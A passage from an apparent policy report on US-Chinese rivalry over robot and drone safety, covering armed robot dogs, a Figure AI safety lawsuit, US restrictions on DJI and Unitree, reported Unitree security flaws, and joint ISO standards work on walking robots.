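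Other manufacturers never pledged not to arm their robots. The American company Ghost Robotics sells robot dogs to militaries and displayed one with a rifle in 2021. Chinese state arms makers have developed armed "robot wolves," which appeared in a Beijing military parade in September 2025. A pledge by civilian companies may have limited value if a state can order the same kind of machine from its own arms industry.

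Competition can also put pressure on the physical safety of unarmed robots. In November 2025, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, sued the company, alleging that it had fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure denied this and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. The lawsuit is only one side's account, but Figure is a private company in a crowded market, so such disputes can arise without state backing.

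### American restrictions on Chinese drones and robots

The United States has restricted Chinese drones in steps. In 2020, it blacklisted DJI, the world's largest drone maker, which limited the company's access to American technology. In December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones, with some exceptions added the following month. Americans could still use drones they already owned, and shops could still sell models that had already been approved.

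Officials justified these measures mainly as protection against spying and sabotage. The measures don't make a drone less likely to crash, and a government that excludes a foreign supplier loses some of its influence over that supplier's safety practices. In January 2025, DJI replaced automatic blocks on flights in many restricted areas of the United States, such as near airports, with warnings to pilots. DJI said the change followed American rules, which make the pilot responsible, and denied that it was political. American law had not required the automatic blocks, so DJI could remove them.

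Robots have raised similar concerns. In May 2025, members of Congress asked the administration to investigate Unitree's links to the Chinese military, and in September the Commerce Department began examining whether imported robots threatened national security. The concern had some technical basis, since independent researchers had found a remote-access service in one Unitree robot dog that could let outsiders control it. Later in 2025, researchers described another flaw that could let an attacker take over several Unitree models by Bluetooth. They said the company had stopped replying to them before they published. Unitree then announced that it had fixed most of the problems. The flaws may have come from carelessness rather than sabotage, but either is a reason to want better reporting between foreign researchers and manufacturers.

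### Do both blocs still write common standards?

American and Chinese engineers still work on common robot safety standards through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Both countries' national standards bodies belong to its robotics committee, which published a major revision of the standard for industrial robots in 2025.

Walking robots need new rules because the usual emergency stop can make them more dangerous. Cutting the power normally stops a robot arm bolted to a factory floor, but it can make a humanoid fall on someone. ISO has therefore begun work on a separate standard for industrial robots that must actively balance to stay upright. Engineers can measure how hard such a robot hits the ground or how far it travels before stopping, so it should be easier to agree on a test for these robots than on one for deceptive AI.

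China is also trying to shape standards more broadly. It has led work on 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). The government agency that produced the count says 29 cover basic matters such as data governance and trustworthiness, while 49 cover particular uses, including smart cities and manufacturing. The count doesn't measure how demanding the standards are or how many companies follow them. At home, China has created a separate standards committee for humanoid robots, with Unitree's founder among its leaders. The committee could submit Chinese proposals to ISO or produce a rival set of rules.

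American export controls generally allow engineers to develop technical standards alongside blacklisted companies. In 2020, the Commerce Department created an exception for standards work with Huawei, a blacklisted Chinese company, because American engineers had become unsure whether they could discuss standards with it. The department extended the exception to other blacklisted companies in 2022. The exception covers the development of standards, but not private advice to a competitor. An American engineer can therefore generally explain to a standards committee how a falling robot might injure someone, even if one of the committee's Chinese members works for a blacklisted company.
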